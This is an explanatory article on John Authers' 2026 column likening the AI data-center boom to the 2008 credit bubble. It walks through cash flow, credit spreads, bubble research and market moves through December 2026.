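# John Authers' comparison of the AI boom to the 2008 credit bubble

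## The column, the market it described and the terms it uses

Since about 2023, a handful of large American technology companies have spent enormous sums on data centers, the warehouses of computer chips that run artificial intelligence. Investors have argued about whether this spending, and the rise in share prices that came with it, amount to a bubble, and most have looked to the dot-com crash of 2000 for guidance. In a Bloomberg column in late July 2026, the financial journalist John Authers wrote that investors had begun to suspect that 2000 was the wrong comparison and to fear something more like 2008, when lenders discovered that borrowers could not repay and that the houses securing the loans were worth far less than assumed. Authers wrote, "For houses then, read data centers now."

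Authers had worked at the Financial Times for 29 years, most recently as its chief markets commentator, when Bloomberg hired him to write a daily column and a newsletter, as Roush reported in *Bloomberg has hired FT's Authers* (2018). He was the paper's investment editor on September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and he took listeners' questions about the economy on New York public radio that day (WNYC, *John Authers*). His first-hand knowledge of that crisis is a reason to trust his account of it, and perhaps also a reason to expect him to see similarities to it in later events.

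Advisor Perspectives, a website for American financial advisers, carried Authers' Bloomberg column on July 31, and BizNews, a South African business site, ran it on August 2. The column discusses results that Meta published on the evening of July 29, so Authers must have finished it within about two days of their release.

### The market in June and July 2026

Authers writes about the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centers. The main ones are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and most lists also include Oracle, which sells business software. Investors group the first four with Apple, Nvidia and Tesla as the "Magnificent Seven".

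Bloomberg's index of the Magnificent Seven peaked on May 29, 2026. *Imagine* (2026), a July post on the economics blog Econbrowser, put the index 12.2% below that peak. The Nasdaq indexes, which hold many more technology companies, set their records in June, so the Magnificent Seven began falling while investors were still bidding up other technology shares.

Stocks then fell on the prospect of higher interest rates. On June 17 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left its main rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, but its policymakers' median forecast for the rate at the end of the year rose from 3.4% to 3.8%. All of the Magnificent Seven fell by at least 1% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink after hawkish signals from Fed* (2026).

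Then the companies began to report their results for the second quarter. On July 22 the market was calm, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/22/2026* recorded a dip of 0.1% in the S&P 500, the index of 500 large American companies. A day later, after reports from Alphabet and Tesla, the Magnificent Seven lost $787 billion of market value, their biggest one-day drop in over a year, as Revell wrote in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (2026). They fell even though Alphabet's results were, according to Authers, far ahead of expectations. He says investors focused instead on the $6 billion of cash the company had burned through and its plans to spend still more.

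On July 29, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix announced a sixfold rise in quarterly profit, but its shares fell 10% because investors had hoped for better. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the most valuable non-financial companies on that exchange, closed 11% below its June record, according to the market report *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed keeps rates unchanged* (2026). After the close, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast from $125 billion to $130 billion, leaving the top at $145 billion, and its shares dropped 4% in late trading. Its cash flow had fallen 91%, according to Fortune's *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (2026). Shares in Microsoft, another heavy spender, rose 0.6% the same evening after its cloud business grew faster than forecast. Investors still seemed willing to accept heavy spending when they could see it bringing in revenue.

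A comparison of closing prices on the two Federal Reserve days shows where the selling fell.

| Index | June 17 | July 29 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average (30 large companies) | 51,492.55 | 51,594.14 | +0.2% |
| S&P 500 | 7,420.10 | 7,316.15 | −1.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite (weighted to technology) | 26,021.66 | 24,442.94 | −6.1% |

Technology stocks fell while the rest of the market hardly moved, and the selloff was some way short of a crash. Afterwards, the S&P 500 still traded at about 20 times the profits analysts expected, compared with a ten-year average of 19.

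It is unclear how much of the fall was due to AI. Oil prices were climbing, there was a war in the Middle East, and three of the twelve voters on the Federal Reserve's committee wanted to raise rates on July 29. Any of these would tend to lower the price of expensive shares. The fall also does not show by itself that investors feared a default, since shareholders who merely thought Nvidia was overpriced would have sold too. Authers therefore has to rely on other evidence that investors' fears had changed, namely their complaints about cash and the price they were paying to insure the companies' debts.

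### The terms, with one small company

An invented company, Larkfield, can illustrate the terms used in both kinds of evidence. Larkfield rents out computing time from a hall full of servers. In a year, its customers pay it $10 million more than it spends on electricity, wages and other running costs. That $10 million is its cash from operations.

Larkfield now builds another hall for $30 million. Money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so Larkfield's free cash flow for the year is minus $20 million. Accountants calculate profit differently, by spreading the cost of a building over the years it is used. If they spread the hall's cost over ten years, they deduct only $3 million in the first year. Larkfield therefore reports a profit of $7 million (leaving out tax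 and a few other things) in a year when it spent $20 million more than it took in. An investor might therefore be pleased with a company's profits and still worry about its cash.

Larkfield has no savings, so it might raise the $20 million by selling bonds. A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to pay fixed interest each year and return the whole sum on a set date. If the US government pays 4% to borrow for ten years and investors want 5.5% from Larkfield, the difference of 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), is Larkfield's credit spread. That spread would cost the company $300,000 a year, and it widens when investors grow more nervous about being repaid.

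Rating agencies publish their own opinions of default risk. An investment-grade rating signals a low risk, and bonds rated below that are called high yield or junk. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk they hold, so a company downgraded to junk loses some of its lenders just when it needs them. A worried bondholder can buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. Its yearly price, also quoted in basis points, tends to move with the spread.

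Finally, suppose the customers do not come, and Larkfield cannot pay the $1.1 million a year it owes in interest. Missing a payment is a default. Many corporate bonds are backed only by the company's promise to pay, but Larkfield has pledged the new hall as collateral, which is property that lenders may seize and sell if the borrower fails to pay. If the hall sells for $12 million, the lenders lose $8 million and the shareholders probably lose everything. It may sell for less, because the most likely reason for an empty hall is that other companies built too many, and their lenders are selling as well.

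If Larkfield had raised the $20 million by selling new shares, the hall would still be empty and its shareholders would have lost money. But a company owes no fixed payment on a share, so Larkfield would have missed no payment and nobody could have forced it to sell the hall. Authers relies on this distinction between shares and debt. In an equity bubble, share prices rise far above what later profits justify, and the losses fall first on shareholders. In a credit bubble, people pay for the rising assets, or for construction, largely with borrowed money, so a fall in prices brings defaults as well as paper losses.

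### The crashes of 2000 and 2008

In the late 1990s investors expected the internet to remake business, and they bid up the shares of almost any company connected with it. Some companies went public before they had made a profit and a few, Authers recalls, before they had any revenue. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, as the economist Paul Krugman notes in *Have We Been Partying Like It's 1999*, and by the autumn of 2002 it had lost more than three quarters of its value. Business investment kept growing for a while after shares began to fall, and peaked in the last quarter of 2000, according to Econbrowser. Good companies' shares fell too. Seven of the most valuable companies of 1999, among them Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, returned minus 60% as a group over the next ten years, according to The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many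 people think*. The fund manager Vitaliy Katsenelson, whom Authers quotes at length, points out in investor.fm's *Today's Market = 1999 Capex + 2008 Credit* that telephone companies had also overbuilt the internet's cables and networks, which accounts of the period often leave out. Even so, the recession that followed was among the mildest in memory, and the internet survived. Authers says that equity manias take from people only wealth that existed on paper. That holds for the economy as a whole but not for every investor, since anyone who bought Cisco at the top paid with real savings.

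The crisis of 2008 began with loans on American houses. Lenders made loans against house prices that could not last, some of them to borrowers with no income, job or assets. Banks bundled the mortgages into securities, which other banks and funds around the world bought, often with borrowed money. When house prices fell and homeowners stopped paying, the holders of these securities could no longer be sure what they owned or which of their trading partners were still solvent. Katsenelson argues that the economy crashed because the financial instruments tied to housing collapsed, not because house prices fell. Coggan describes the general mechanism in *More bubble signs*. When a boom falters, investors who have bought with borrowed money must sell to meet their debts, and if enough of them sell at once, they drive the price down further. In 2008 the crisis spread to companies that had nothing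 to do with housing. Lenders who feared default asked for higher interest, which made default more likely, until many firms could not borrow at all and the Great Recession followed.

### How far Authers takes the comparison

Authers writes that it would be "hyperbole" to claim that data centers could cause a full repeat of 2008. He uses the crisis as "the template for the risks we should monitor". The indicators he names are free cash flow and, above all, the price of credit default swaps.

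This kind of claim is rather hard to refute. Months without a banking panic would not count against it, because Authers did not forecast one. It would be weakened if its indicators proved unreliable, for instance if credit default swaps became more expensive for companies that could comfortably pay their debts, or if the real danger built up somewhere that neither cash flow nor swap prices would reveal.

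It is also somewhat unclear whether the column is about investors' beliefs or Authers' own. Much of it reports a change of mood among investors, supported by quotations from strategists and fund managers. But Authers also writes in his own voice that the parallels with 2008 are "evident", which is a claim about the companies and their debts. Investors could be mistaken in their new fear of a credit bubble, or there could be one that they have underpriced. The July selloff is evidence of their mood, but very weak evidence about the debts. Authers sees some good in the mood however the debts turn out, and ends by calling it healthy that wary lenders now govern the spending, instead of shareholders who take comfort from 1999.

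## The case that 2008 is the right comparison

In the text that Advisor Perspectives carried, Authers begins by granting that AI shares are less inflated than dot-com shares were, because the profits of chipmakers and other suppliers have risen along with their share prices. He adds that stock market crashes did not stop canals, railroads, cars or the internet, and need not stop AI. Authers thinks these points should not reassure investors who expected a repeat of 2000, because the companies increasingly rely on borrowed money.

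### Houses and data centers

In Authers' comparison, data centers take the place of the overvalued houses of 2008. A data center is worth roughly what customers will pay for its computing power over its working life. So if demand does not appear, the owner's income and the value of the lenders' collateral fall together.

Collateral protects a lender well when one borrower fails through bad luck or bad management, since somebody else will want the property, but poorly when every borrower has made the same bet. Mortgage lenders had this problem in 2008, and a lender with a portfolio of data centers would have it too.

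The comparison with 2008 fits best for a company such as Larkfield, which has one business and has pledged its hall as collateral. It is weaker for Alphabet or Microsoft, which can repay lenders from advertising or office software profits even if a new data center stands empty. Authers does not distinguish between these two kinds of borrower.

The columnist Munchau (2026) agrees that big financial crises generally come from too much debt and seldom from falling share prices. But he calls subprime lending "a scam from the outset", in which banks made loans that borrowers could not possibly service once the interest rate reset. He thinks an AI crash would come from excessive optimism and bad timing, as the dot-com crash did, with companies forced to repay their debts before their investments paid off. This difference is real, but it may not help lenders much, because they can lose just as heavily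 on an honest loan. Authers' argument requires only that the collateral be overvalued.

### Why the companies keep building

Viktor Shvets of the financial group Macquarie explains to Authers that companies that see a risk of overbuilding keep investing because they believe falling behind would be far more dangerous than investing too much and earning less. He calls this "as good a recipe for a bubble as any". If two rivals each think the winner will take the whole market, for example, each builds enough capacity to serve all of it. Half of the total is then surplus, although neither company has acted foolishly given what it fears.

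This explains overbuilding well, but not how the building is financed. Companies could fund the race with their own cash or by issuing new shares. To show that the race would lead to a credit bubble, Authers also has to explain why the companies would run short of cash.

Authers argues that investors misunderstood the AI business. A decade ago they were excited about Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google, which could grow with almost no extra capital. Rob Almeida, chief investment strategist at the fund manager MFS, says that when someone opens a Netflix account the whole fee is profit, because one more viewer costs the company almost nothing. Every AI query, by contrast, uses electricity, memory and computing capacity.

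Some invented numbers show why this matters. Two companies each have sales of $100 million and costs of $80 million. The first company's costs are all fixed. The second has fixed costs of $20 million and spends another 60 cents on every dollar of sales. If sales double, the first company's profit rises from $20 million to $120 million, while the second's rises only to $60 million. An investor who values the second company like the first will expect far too much cash from its growth. The second company may also have to build another data center before its sales can double at all. (Almeida says that AI has "no leverage", but he means operating leverage, the tendency of profit to grow faster than sales. It has nothing to do with debt.)

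Almeida exaggerates a little, since Netflix must keep paying for films and programs. And plenty of businesses with high running costs are very profitable. His point is a reason for investors to expect less cash from AI than they got from the internet companies of the 2010s, but it doesn't establish whether the cash will cover the interest.

Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers describes the same change of view. For some years, he says, investors treated all spending by the hyperscalers as good, in the spirit of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's remark that you miss every shot you don't take. But a shot at a fixed net costs a player like Gretzky essentially nothing, whereas shots at the moving target of AI dominance are expensive. In the dot-com years, Authers writes, investors instead punished companies for cutting their losses, because it meant they were investing less. Amazon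 went public in 1997 and did not turn a profit until 2003. The hyperscalers have less patient shareholders and shrinking cash reserves, so they have turned to lenders. Authers reports expectations that they would borrow more than $200 billion in 2026, up from $125 billion the year before.

The Federal Reserve held interest rates low for a decade after 2008 and again after the pandemic. David Roberts of the investment firm Nedgroup says the hyperscalers borrowed heavily in those years to buy rivals and expand, and that the debt was "too cheap, so they got away with it". When rates are very low, even poor projects can cover their interest, so companies and lenders don't learn which projects are poor. Now that lenders charge more, Roberts thinks expanding on a "wing and a prayer" has become much more dangerous.

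This is probably the loosest of the parallels. A company that sold ten-year fixed-rate bonds in 2020 pays the 2020 rate until they mature, so that cheap debt is an advantage today. Higher rates hurt when it borrows more or refinances a maturing bond. Roberts' description of companies borrowing heavily also fits awkwardly with Authers' description of the hyperscalers as businesses that used to need little capital.

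### What borrowed money changes

Suppose an asset worth 100 falls to 60. If its holders own it outright, they lose 40, but nobody defaults and no lender can force them to sell.

If the owners instead put in 20 and borrowed the other 80, they lose their entire 20. The lenders have a claim of 80 on something worth 60, so they lose 20, a quarter of what they lent. The total loss is still 40, but the lenders bear half of it, though they thought they were taking much less risk than the owners.

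The effect on each lender depends on how much it has lent against such assets. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, funded with 900 of other people's money and 100 of its own capital. If it has lent 400 against assets like this one, it loses a quarter of that, or 100, which wipes out its capital. If it has lent only 40, it loses 10 and stays in business. In general, a bank fails when the share of its assets in these loans, multiplied by the fraction lost on each, reaches its capital ratio. In the first case, 40% times 25% equals the bank's capital ratio of 10%.

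Forced sales increase the losses. If owners and lenders sell in a hurry and push the price down from 60 to 50, the lenders lose 30 on each loan of 80, or 37.5%. A bank with the same capital now fails if such loans make up only about 27% of its assets. Authers has this kind of spiral in mind when he writes that credit crashes lead to "losses, forced sales and bankruptcies", and he quotes Katsenelson's essay on investor.fm to the same effect.

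The line between a stock market crash and a credit crash is less clear than Authers suggests, because people also buy shares with borrowed money. The Property and Freedom Society, a libertarian group, published an early response to his column, a blog post titled *Cracks in the AI Bubble, Even Nostradamus needs a Lifeline*. The post quotes Authers with approval and adds the case of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specialized in AI and had borrowed heavily. The fund gained more than 1,000% between its start in 2024 and May 2026. When AI shares fell, it lost 67% in a month and had to sell billions of dollars of holdings to the investment firm Citadel to satisfy its lenders. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared the episode to a bank run. The case supports Authers' view that borrowed money does the damage, but it also shows that a fall in share prices alone can set off forced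 sales, even if no data center stands empty.

### The historical record

In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) tested whether bubbles do more harm when credit is growing fast, using data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. They counted a price rise as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices climbed more than one standard deviation above the country's long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years.

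The paper next classified every recession by whether a bubble had come before it and whether bank lending in the preceding expansion had grown faster or slower than that country's average. It then tracked output per person for five years from the business-cycle peak, allowing for credit growth itself and for inflation, interest rates, investment and other conditions at the start. In recessions with no bubble before them, output per person was about 7% above its old peak after five years (about 8% in the postwar data). The table shows how far below this level, in percentage points, output per person was in the fifth year for recessions that followed a bubble.

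| Before the recession | 1870–2013 | 1948–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share bubble, slow credit growth | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Share bubble, fast credit growth | −3.7 | −1.5 |
| Housing bubble, slow credit growth | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Housing bubble, fast credit growth | −8.5 | −7.5 |

In both periods, housing bubbles and share bubbles did more harm when credit had grown fast, as Authers would expect, but most of the extra harm comes from housing. In the full sample, fast credit growth adds 4.5 points to the harm from a housing bubble and only 1.3 points to the harm from a share bubble, which is within the margin of error. In the postwar data, neither figure for share bubbles is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a later summary that leaves out the years from 2007 on, *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), the same three economists found no significant difference between recoveries from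 share bubbles with fast credit growth and recoveries from those with slow credit growth.

The paper also found that recessions after housing bubbles came with a financial crisis more often than those after bubbles in shares alone. A crisis accompanied seven of the 37 postwar recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone (19%), and 14 of the 25 that followed a housing bubble, with or without a share bubble (56%). These are associations, and the authors warn that share prices may sometimes fall because investors see a recession coming.

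### From mortgages to one industry's bonds

These results apply only indirectly to data centers. Jordà and colleagues measured bank lending to the whole economy, so they left out bonds, which the hyperscalers use heavily. For share prices, they used broad national indexes, and by the end of July 2026 the S&P 500 had hardly fallen. Most home buyers borrow, and a large part of the population owns a home, so a fall in house prices makes millions of households cut their spending at once. A fall in data center prices would not affect their owners in a comparable way.

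In a follow-up study, *Zombies at Large?* (2021), Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues addressed this gap by gathering data on business debt, including corporate bonds, and comparing 150 business cycles. When household debt had risen by ten percentage points of GDP in the five years before a recession, output per person was still 0.1% below its old peak five years after the recession began. When business debt had risen by the same amount, output per person was 4.2% above the peak, compared with 4.0% in normal times. The worst recessions were also no worse after business borrowing booms, even when a financial crisis accompanied the recession.

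Jordà and colleagues think this is because companies can shed debts more easily than people can. A company's creditors can claim only what the company owns, and they often gain by agreeing to reduce the debt and keep the business running. A family whose income falls still owes the whole mortgage. They found that where the law made restructuring a company's debts slow and costly, recoveries from business borrowing could be as sluggish as those from household borrowing.

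This weakens the comparison with 2008, and the size of the borrowing weakens it further. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so ten percentage points would be about $3 trillion. If hyperscalers borrowed $200 billion a year for five years, they would add $1 trillion, only about a third of that. Smaller builders would add to the total, and the yearly sums may keep growing.

Other economists disagree about business debt. In *Corporate Debt, Boom-Bust Cycles, and Financial Crises*, Ivashina, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2024) studied 114 economies from 1940 to 2014 and found that booms in corporate debt do predict crises, even after allowing for household debt. Companies also accounted for three quarters of the loans that went bad in downturns. The link with later crises was stronger when borrowers had pledged collateral whose value rises and falls with the economy. Data centers seem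 to be collateral of this kind, so this finding supports Authers' comparison more than anything in *Leveraged bubbles* does.

*Predictable Financial Crises*, by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), also links business borrowing to financial crises. In postwar data, when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years in either the business or the household sector, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

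These results are partly compatible with the reassuring ones, since business debt might make a crisis more likely without making a recession any deeper. But Ivashina and colleagues also found slower recoveries after crises that followed corporate debt booms, which does conflict with the reassuring results. Their sample is much wider than 17 rich countries and probably includes many places where bankruptcy is slow, so both findings may be right about the countries they cover. American courts are fairly good at restructuring companies, which is some reason to give the reassuring result more weight for the United States.

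These studies all use totals for an economy or large parts of it, and a boom in one industry could cause serious trouble without showing up in those totals. *Leveraged bubbles* mentions an example, the American panic of 1907. Speculators in the United Copper Company had bet on the price of copper. When the price collapsed, the company failed, and so did its main creditor, the Knickerbocker Trust, then the third-largest financial institution in the country. A wave of bank failures followed. Copper was a small part of the economy, but Knickerbocker was like the bank with 400 out on one kind of loan. For Authers' comparison, the AI companies' total borrowing therefore matters less than whether any important lender has concentrated its money in them.

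A recession also doesn't require a credit crash. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) expects that a bursting AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the slump that ended the 1990s technology boom, with unemployment elevated for several years. If he is right, investors were wrong to take comfort from 2000, even if lenders come through unharmed.

### Are nervous lenders a good sign?

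By the autumn, other writers were making the comparison in stronger terms. Elwes (2026), in *Twenty years on from the start of the financial crisis*, thought the situation looked even more worrying than in 2006. In November the European Central Bank saw parallels with both the dot-com and subprime bubbles because AI companies had turned to debt so quickly (Lichtenberg, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, 2026).

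Authers ends a column about the danger of a credit bubble by saying it is healthy for wary lenders to govern the spending, and there is a sensible argument for this. Shareholders can make many times their stake if a company wins the AI race, so they may tolerate a lot of waste. Bondholders get the interest and principal at best, so they care mostly about whether the company can pay. If bondholders become worried early, they charge more, weak projects don't get built, and the bubble stays small.

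The economist Jason Furman made this argument at more length four months later in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). He says he is nervous too, and that if the AI boom hides a big problem, he would expect to find it in the financial system. But he is most reassured by the fact that everyone else is nervous. He says the time to worry is when people build their plans around something they wrongly believe is completely safe. Before 2008, people believed that securities made from mortgages were completely safe.

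If Furman is right, the fear that Authers reports makes the present less like the years just before the 2008 crisis, when lenders were calm. The resemblance weakens further as lenders take the comparison more seriously. The column can still be good advice, since people who watch for a danger may avoid it.

More awkwardly, parts of Authers' own column are hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders are governing the spending. He says that the hyperscalers are reluctant to cut back even in the face of growing skepticism about credit, and that spectacular AI revenues have so far kept credit investors "at bay". His main examples of behavior from 2008, the falls in Alphabet and Meta after they reported their cash flows, are of shareholders selling. Meta raised the bottom of its spending forecast that week. In July 2026 lenders were asking for more money to bear the risk, but there was little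 sign that the largest companies were building less as a result.

Lenders' caution can also come too late, as it did in 2008. Suppose Larkfield has spent $15 million on its $30 million hall when its lenders refuse to lend any more. A half-built hall earns nothing and would sell for very little, so the refusal may cause the default they feared. If they had refused before construction began, Larkfield would not have built anything or taken on the debt.

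## The case for comparing AI shares with dot-com shares

Many investors still think the main danger is that AI shares cost too much. They take 1999 as their model, expect shareholders to bear most of the losses, and judge the danger by comparing share prices with profits.

### Three price-earnings ratios

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. If Larkfield's shares are worth $140 million in total and the company earns $7 million a year, its ratio is 20, so an investor pays $20 for each dollar of yearly profit.

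The forward ratio uses the profit analysts expect over the next 12 months. Butters (2025), in *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500*, gives an example for the S&P 500. The index closed at 6,890.59 on October 29, 2025, and analysts expected earnings of $298.56 per index unit, so the forward ratio was 6,890.59 ÷ 298.56, or 23.1.

Profits jump in booms and collapse in recessions, so a single year's figure can mislead. The economists Robert Shiller and John Campbell therefore developed the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. The choice of ratio now makes a large difference. On April 15, 2026, GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) put the S&P 500's ordinary price-earnings ratio at 25.1 and its CAPE at 38.7. These figures imply that the companies earned about $278 per index unit in the past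 year, compared with an average of about $180 a year over the past ten.

The forward ratio peaked on March 23, 2000, according to a release from the data firm FactSet on Publicnow. The CAPE had peaked three months earlier. In June 2026 the CAPE reached its highest level since that peak, according to Shiller's data, cited in Bouw's *How to spot an AI bubble before it pops*. Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026) gives a CAPE reading for September, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) gives the forward ratio for early November.

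| S&P 500 | Dot-com peak | Mid-2026 | Latest reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward ratio | 24.4 (March 2000) | about 20 (July 29) | 17.7 (November 5) | 19.1 (ten years) |
| CAPE | 44.2 (December 1999) | 41.0 (June) | 40.3 (September) | about 17 (long run) |

American shares in 2026 were nearly as expensive as at the height of the dot-com boom by the CAPE, but cheaper than usual by the forward ratio. The two measures differ because expected profits rose very fast. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports Yardeni Research's calculation that forecasts rose 31% between the start of the year and October 21, while the index rose 13.3%. The forward ratio therefore fell 13.5% (1.133 ÷ 1.31 = 0.865), even though share prices rose. The change in expected profits has little effect on the CAPE, because most of the ten years it covers came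 before the AI boom.

### Why Authers finds 1999 almost reassuring

Authers wrote in the column on Advisor Perspectives that comparisons with 1999 had given investors "some perverse reassurance". He mentioned the chipmakers' real profits, the survival of railroads and the internet, and the fact that Microsoft and Apple, whose shares investors could buy in both booms, are much cheaper now than in the dot-com boom.

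Share prices since the column partly support him. In October 2025 the technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at 32.0 times expected profits, well above the whole index. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo judged AI shares to be more expensive than dot-com shares were in 1999 (Basu, *AI boom, old bubble*, 2026). But on November 5, 2026, the technology sector's ratio of price to expected profits fell below that of the whole index for the first time since 2017 (EconoTimes, *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount*, 2026). In early 2000, by contrast, technology shares were far more expensive than the rest of the market.

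In early August, Citi (2026) pointed to another difference. During the dot-com bubble, companies began committing to new equipment less far in advance as they lost confidence, whereas in 2026 they were committing unusually early. Early commitments are fairly weak evidence that the boom is healthy, because companies also order early when equipment is scarce. A company that has committed years ahead will also find it harder to cut back if customers don't appear.

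Railroads and the internet survived, but that is less of a comfort to shareholders than to society. Investors could own the right companies in 1999 and still lose money for a decade. Authers also qualifies his remark about prices, saying the shares don't look particularly expensive if the profits "can be sustained".

### The reply from the valuation camp

A chipmaker's sales are its customers' capital expenditure, which makes its profits easy to overestimate. Suppose a chipmaker has sales of $20 billion, fixed costs of $4 billion and other costs of 30 cents per dollar of sales. It earns $10 billion, so at a market value of $150 billion its price-to-earnings ratio is 15. If the hyperscalers then cut their orders by 30%, its profit falls to $5.8 billion and, at the same share price, its ratio rises to 26. The ratio of 15 made the shares look cheap because it was based on peak profits.

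Profits across the market were also unusually high. FactSet reported that S&P 500 companies had their second-highest net profit margin in more than 15 years in the third quarter of 2026. Shiller and Campbell's ratio is useful here because it does not depend on a very good year lasting. But if AI has permanently raised what these companies can earn, the ratio is less useful because it includes earnings from years that are no longer relevant.

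In *Valuing AI*, the fund manager Jeremy Grantham (2026) defines a bubble without reference to profits, as a price two standard deviations above its long-term, inflation-adjusted trend. His firm, GMO, studied more than 300 such episodes in many kinds of asset and found only a few in which the world had really changed, including oil after 1970. American shares have met the definition for a long time, and he expects them to return to trend "sooner or later". The study is a good reason to distrust claims that this time is different. But the definition alone cannot distinguish an overpriced market from one in which profits have permanently increased, and Grantham gives investors no date to act on.

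The CAPE is also a poor guide to timing. Leger finds that high valuations have little power to predict returns over the next one to five years. They matter more over longer periods, and his model predicts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year for 16 years. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $123. The same $100 in a 16-year Treasury bond paying 5% would grow to about $218 with interest reinvested. Shareholders could therefore do very badly without a crash. George Athanassakos, a finance professor who tells Bouw that a bubble is "definitely in the works", concedes that the CAPE has lost some of its following and that nobody should rely on it alone.

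Higher interest rates also make the low forward ratio less reassuring. At a ratio of 17.7, investors get $5.65 of expected profit for every $100 they pay. In early December a ten-year Treasury bond paid about $5.02 per $100, and that payment didn't depend on demand for AI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, still lists the prices of risky assets among the financial system's vulnerabilities, alongside government debt and private credit. The Bank is apparently worried about both shares and loans.

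### How much depends on a few companies

The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value. An index built this way might hold one company worth $370 billion and nine worth $70 billion each. If the largest falls 20% and the others each rise 5%, the index drops by about 4%. An equal-weight index of the same ten companies rises by 2.5%.

Much of the S&P 500's high valuation comes from its largest technology companies (Walters, 2025, *The S&P 500 Is Making History to End 2025*), so someone who buys an index fund to spread risk is making a large bet on AI. In September 2026 the trader Jason Goepfert noticed that the S&P 500 had risen at least 1% in a day, to within 1% of a record, while more of its companies were at one-year lows than at one-year highs. This had last happened on December 21, 1999, and before that in July 1929 (Switzer, 2026, *Dotcom deja vu*). Two precedents for such a specific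 combination are weak evidence, and the pattern soon changed. By November 7 AI shares had fallen, but the equal-weight S&P 500 was near its record (Yardeni, 2026, *US MARKETS CALL*).

That is good news for the other companies, but many American households hold the ordinary index in their retirement accounts. Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by roughly three cents for every dollar of share wealth they lose. On that assumption, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or 1% of American GDP, even if no borrower defaulted. This is the valuation camp's best answer to Authers' remark that equity manias destroy only paper wealth. People spend partly according to what they believe they own, so other people can lose their jobs when paper wealth disappears.

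### What prices miss and what debts miss

A price-earnings ratio contains almost no information about how much a company owes. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million after interest and have shares worth $150 million, giving both a ratio of 15. One has no debt. The other owes $200 million at 6%, so it earns $22 million before interest and pays $12 million of that to its lenders. If each company's profit before interest falls by half, the company without debt still makes $5 million, but the indebted company makes $11 million and cannot cover its interest.

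Measures of debt have the reverse fault. A company might earn $10 million and owe nothing, but have shares worth $1 billion. Its profits would have to grow 10% a year for 20 years before today's price was about 15 times earnings. If investors stop believing in that growth, they may lose most of their money, but a lender would still have been right to see no danger to its own.

An investor who watched only share prices could therefore miss the risk at a company like Oracle, if its profits looked healthy while its debts grew. Credit default swaps might not reflect the risk of a large fall in Nvidia's shares, which could ruin shareholders without hurting bondholders. Price-earnings ratios are also not enough on their own, because profits can rise while cash runs short.

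The two dangers are connected, however, because a fall in shares makes it harder to raise money. A company that wants $10 billion from new investors must sell a stake twice as large if its value has halved. This matters most for AI companies that are losing money and hope to list on the stock market. The Globe and Mail argues that their trouble would spread to the hyperscalers, presumably because these AI companies rent much of the new computing power. If they can't raise money, they rent fewer chips. The hyperscalers then need fewer data centers and order less from the chipmakers, whose profits and shares fall.

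Lenders and shareholders also rely on many of the same forecasts. Switzer reports Slok as saying that analysts expect the hyperscalers' cash from operations to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion by 2030. Much of the value of the shares depends on that growth, and the companies would use the same cash to service their debts. Shareholders would lose money well before lenders did, because a company can miss an ambitious forecast by a wide margin and still pay its interest. Falls in share prices might therefore give early warning of credit trouble, but many would be false alarms.

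### AI shares after the column

The main American indexes moved a good deal between July 29, the day Meta reported its results, and December 4, 2026, but ended close to where they started. Judging by the closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), the S&P 500 was 0.3% lower, the Nasdaq Composite 1.0% lower and the Dow 1.6% lower.

The S&P 500 recovered from the July selloff and was almost back at its record by the third week of September. The Nasdaq gained 2.8% on September 21. Switzer credits hopes of a deal with Iran and the rapid success of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, which investors took as a sign that demand for chips would grow.

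The next large fall came in the two weeks to November 5, when the S&P 500 lost between 5% and 6%. The Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a peak. Yardeni attributes that week's selling to politics. Democrats had swept Congress in the midterm elections, and investors expected a backlash against data centers. Some profit news was also disappointing. S&P 500 companies were beating analysts' estimates by only 2.7%, compared with an average of 7.5% over the past five years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). FactSet also found that the Magnificent Seven's third-quarter profits were growing more slowly than those of the other 493 companies. In October, analysts had expected this to happen in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent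 Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026).

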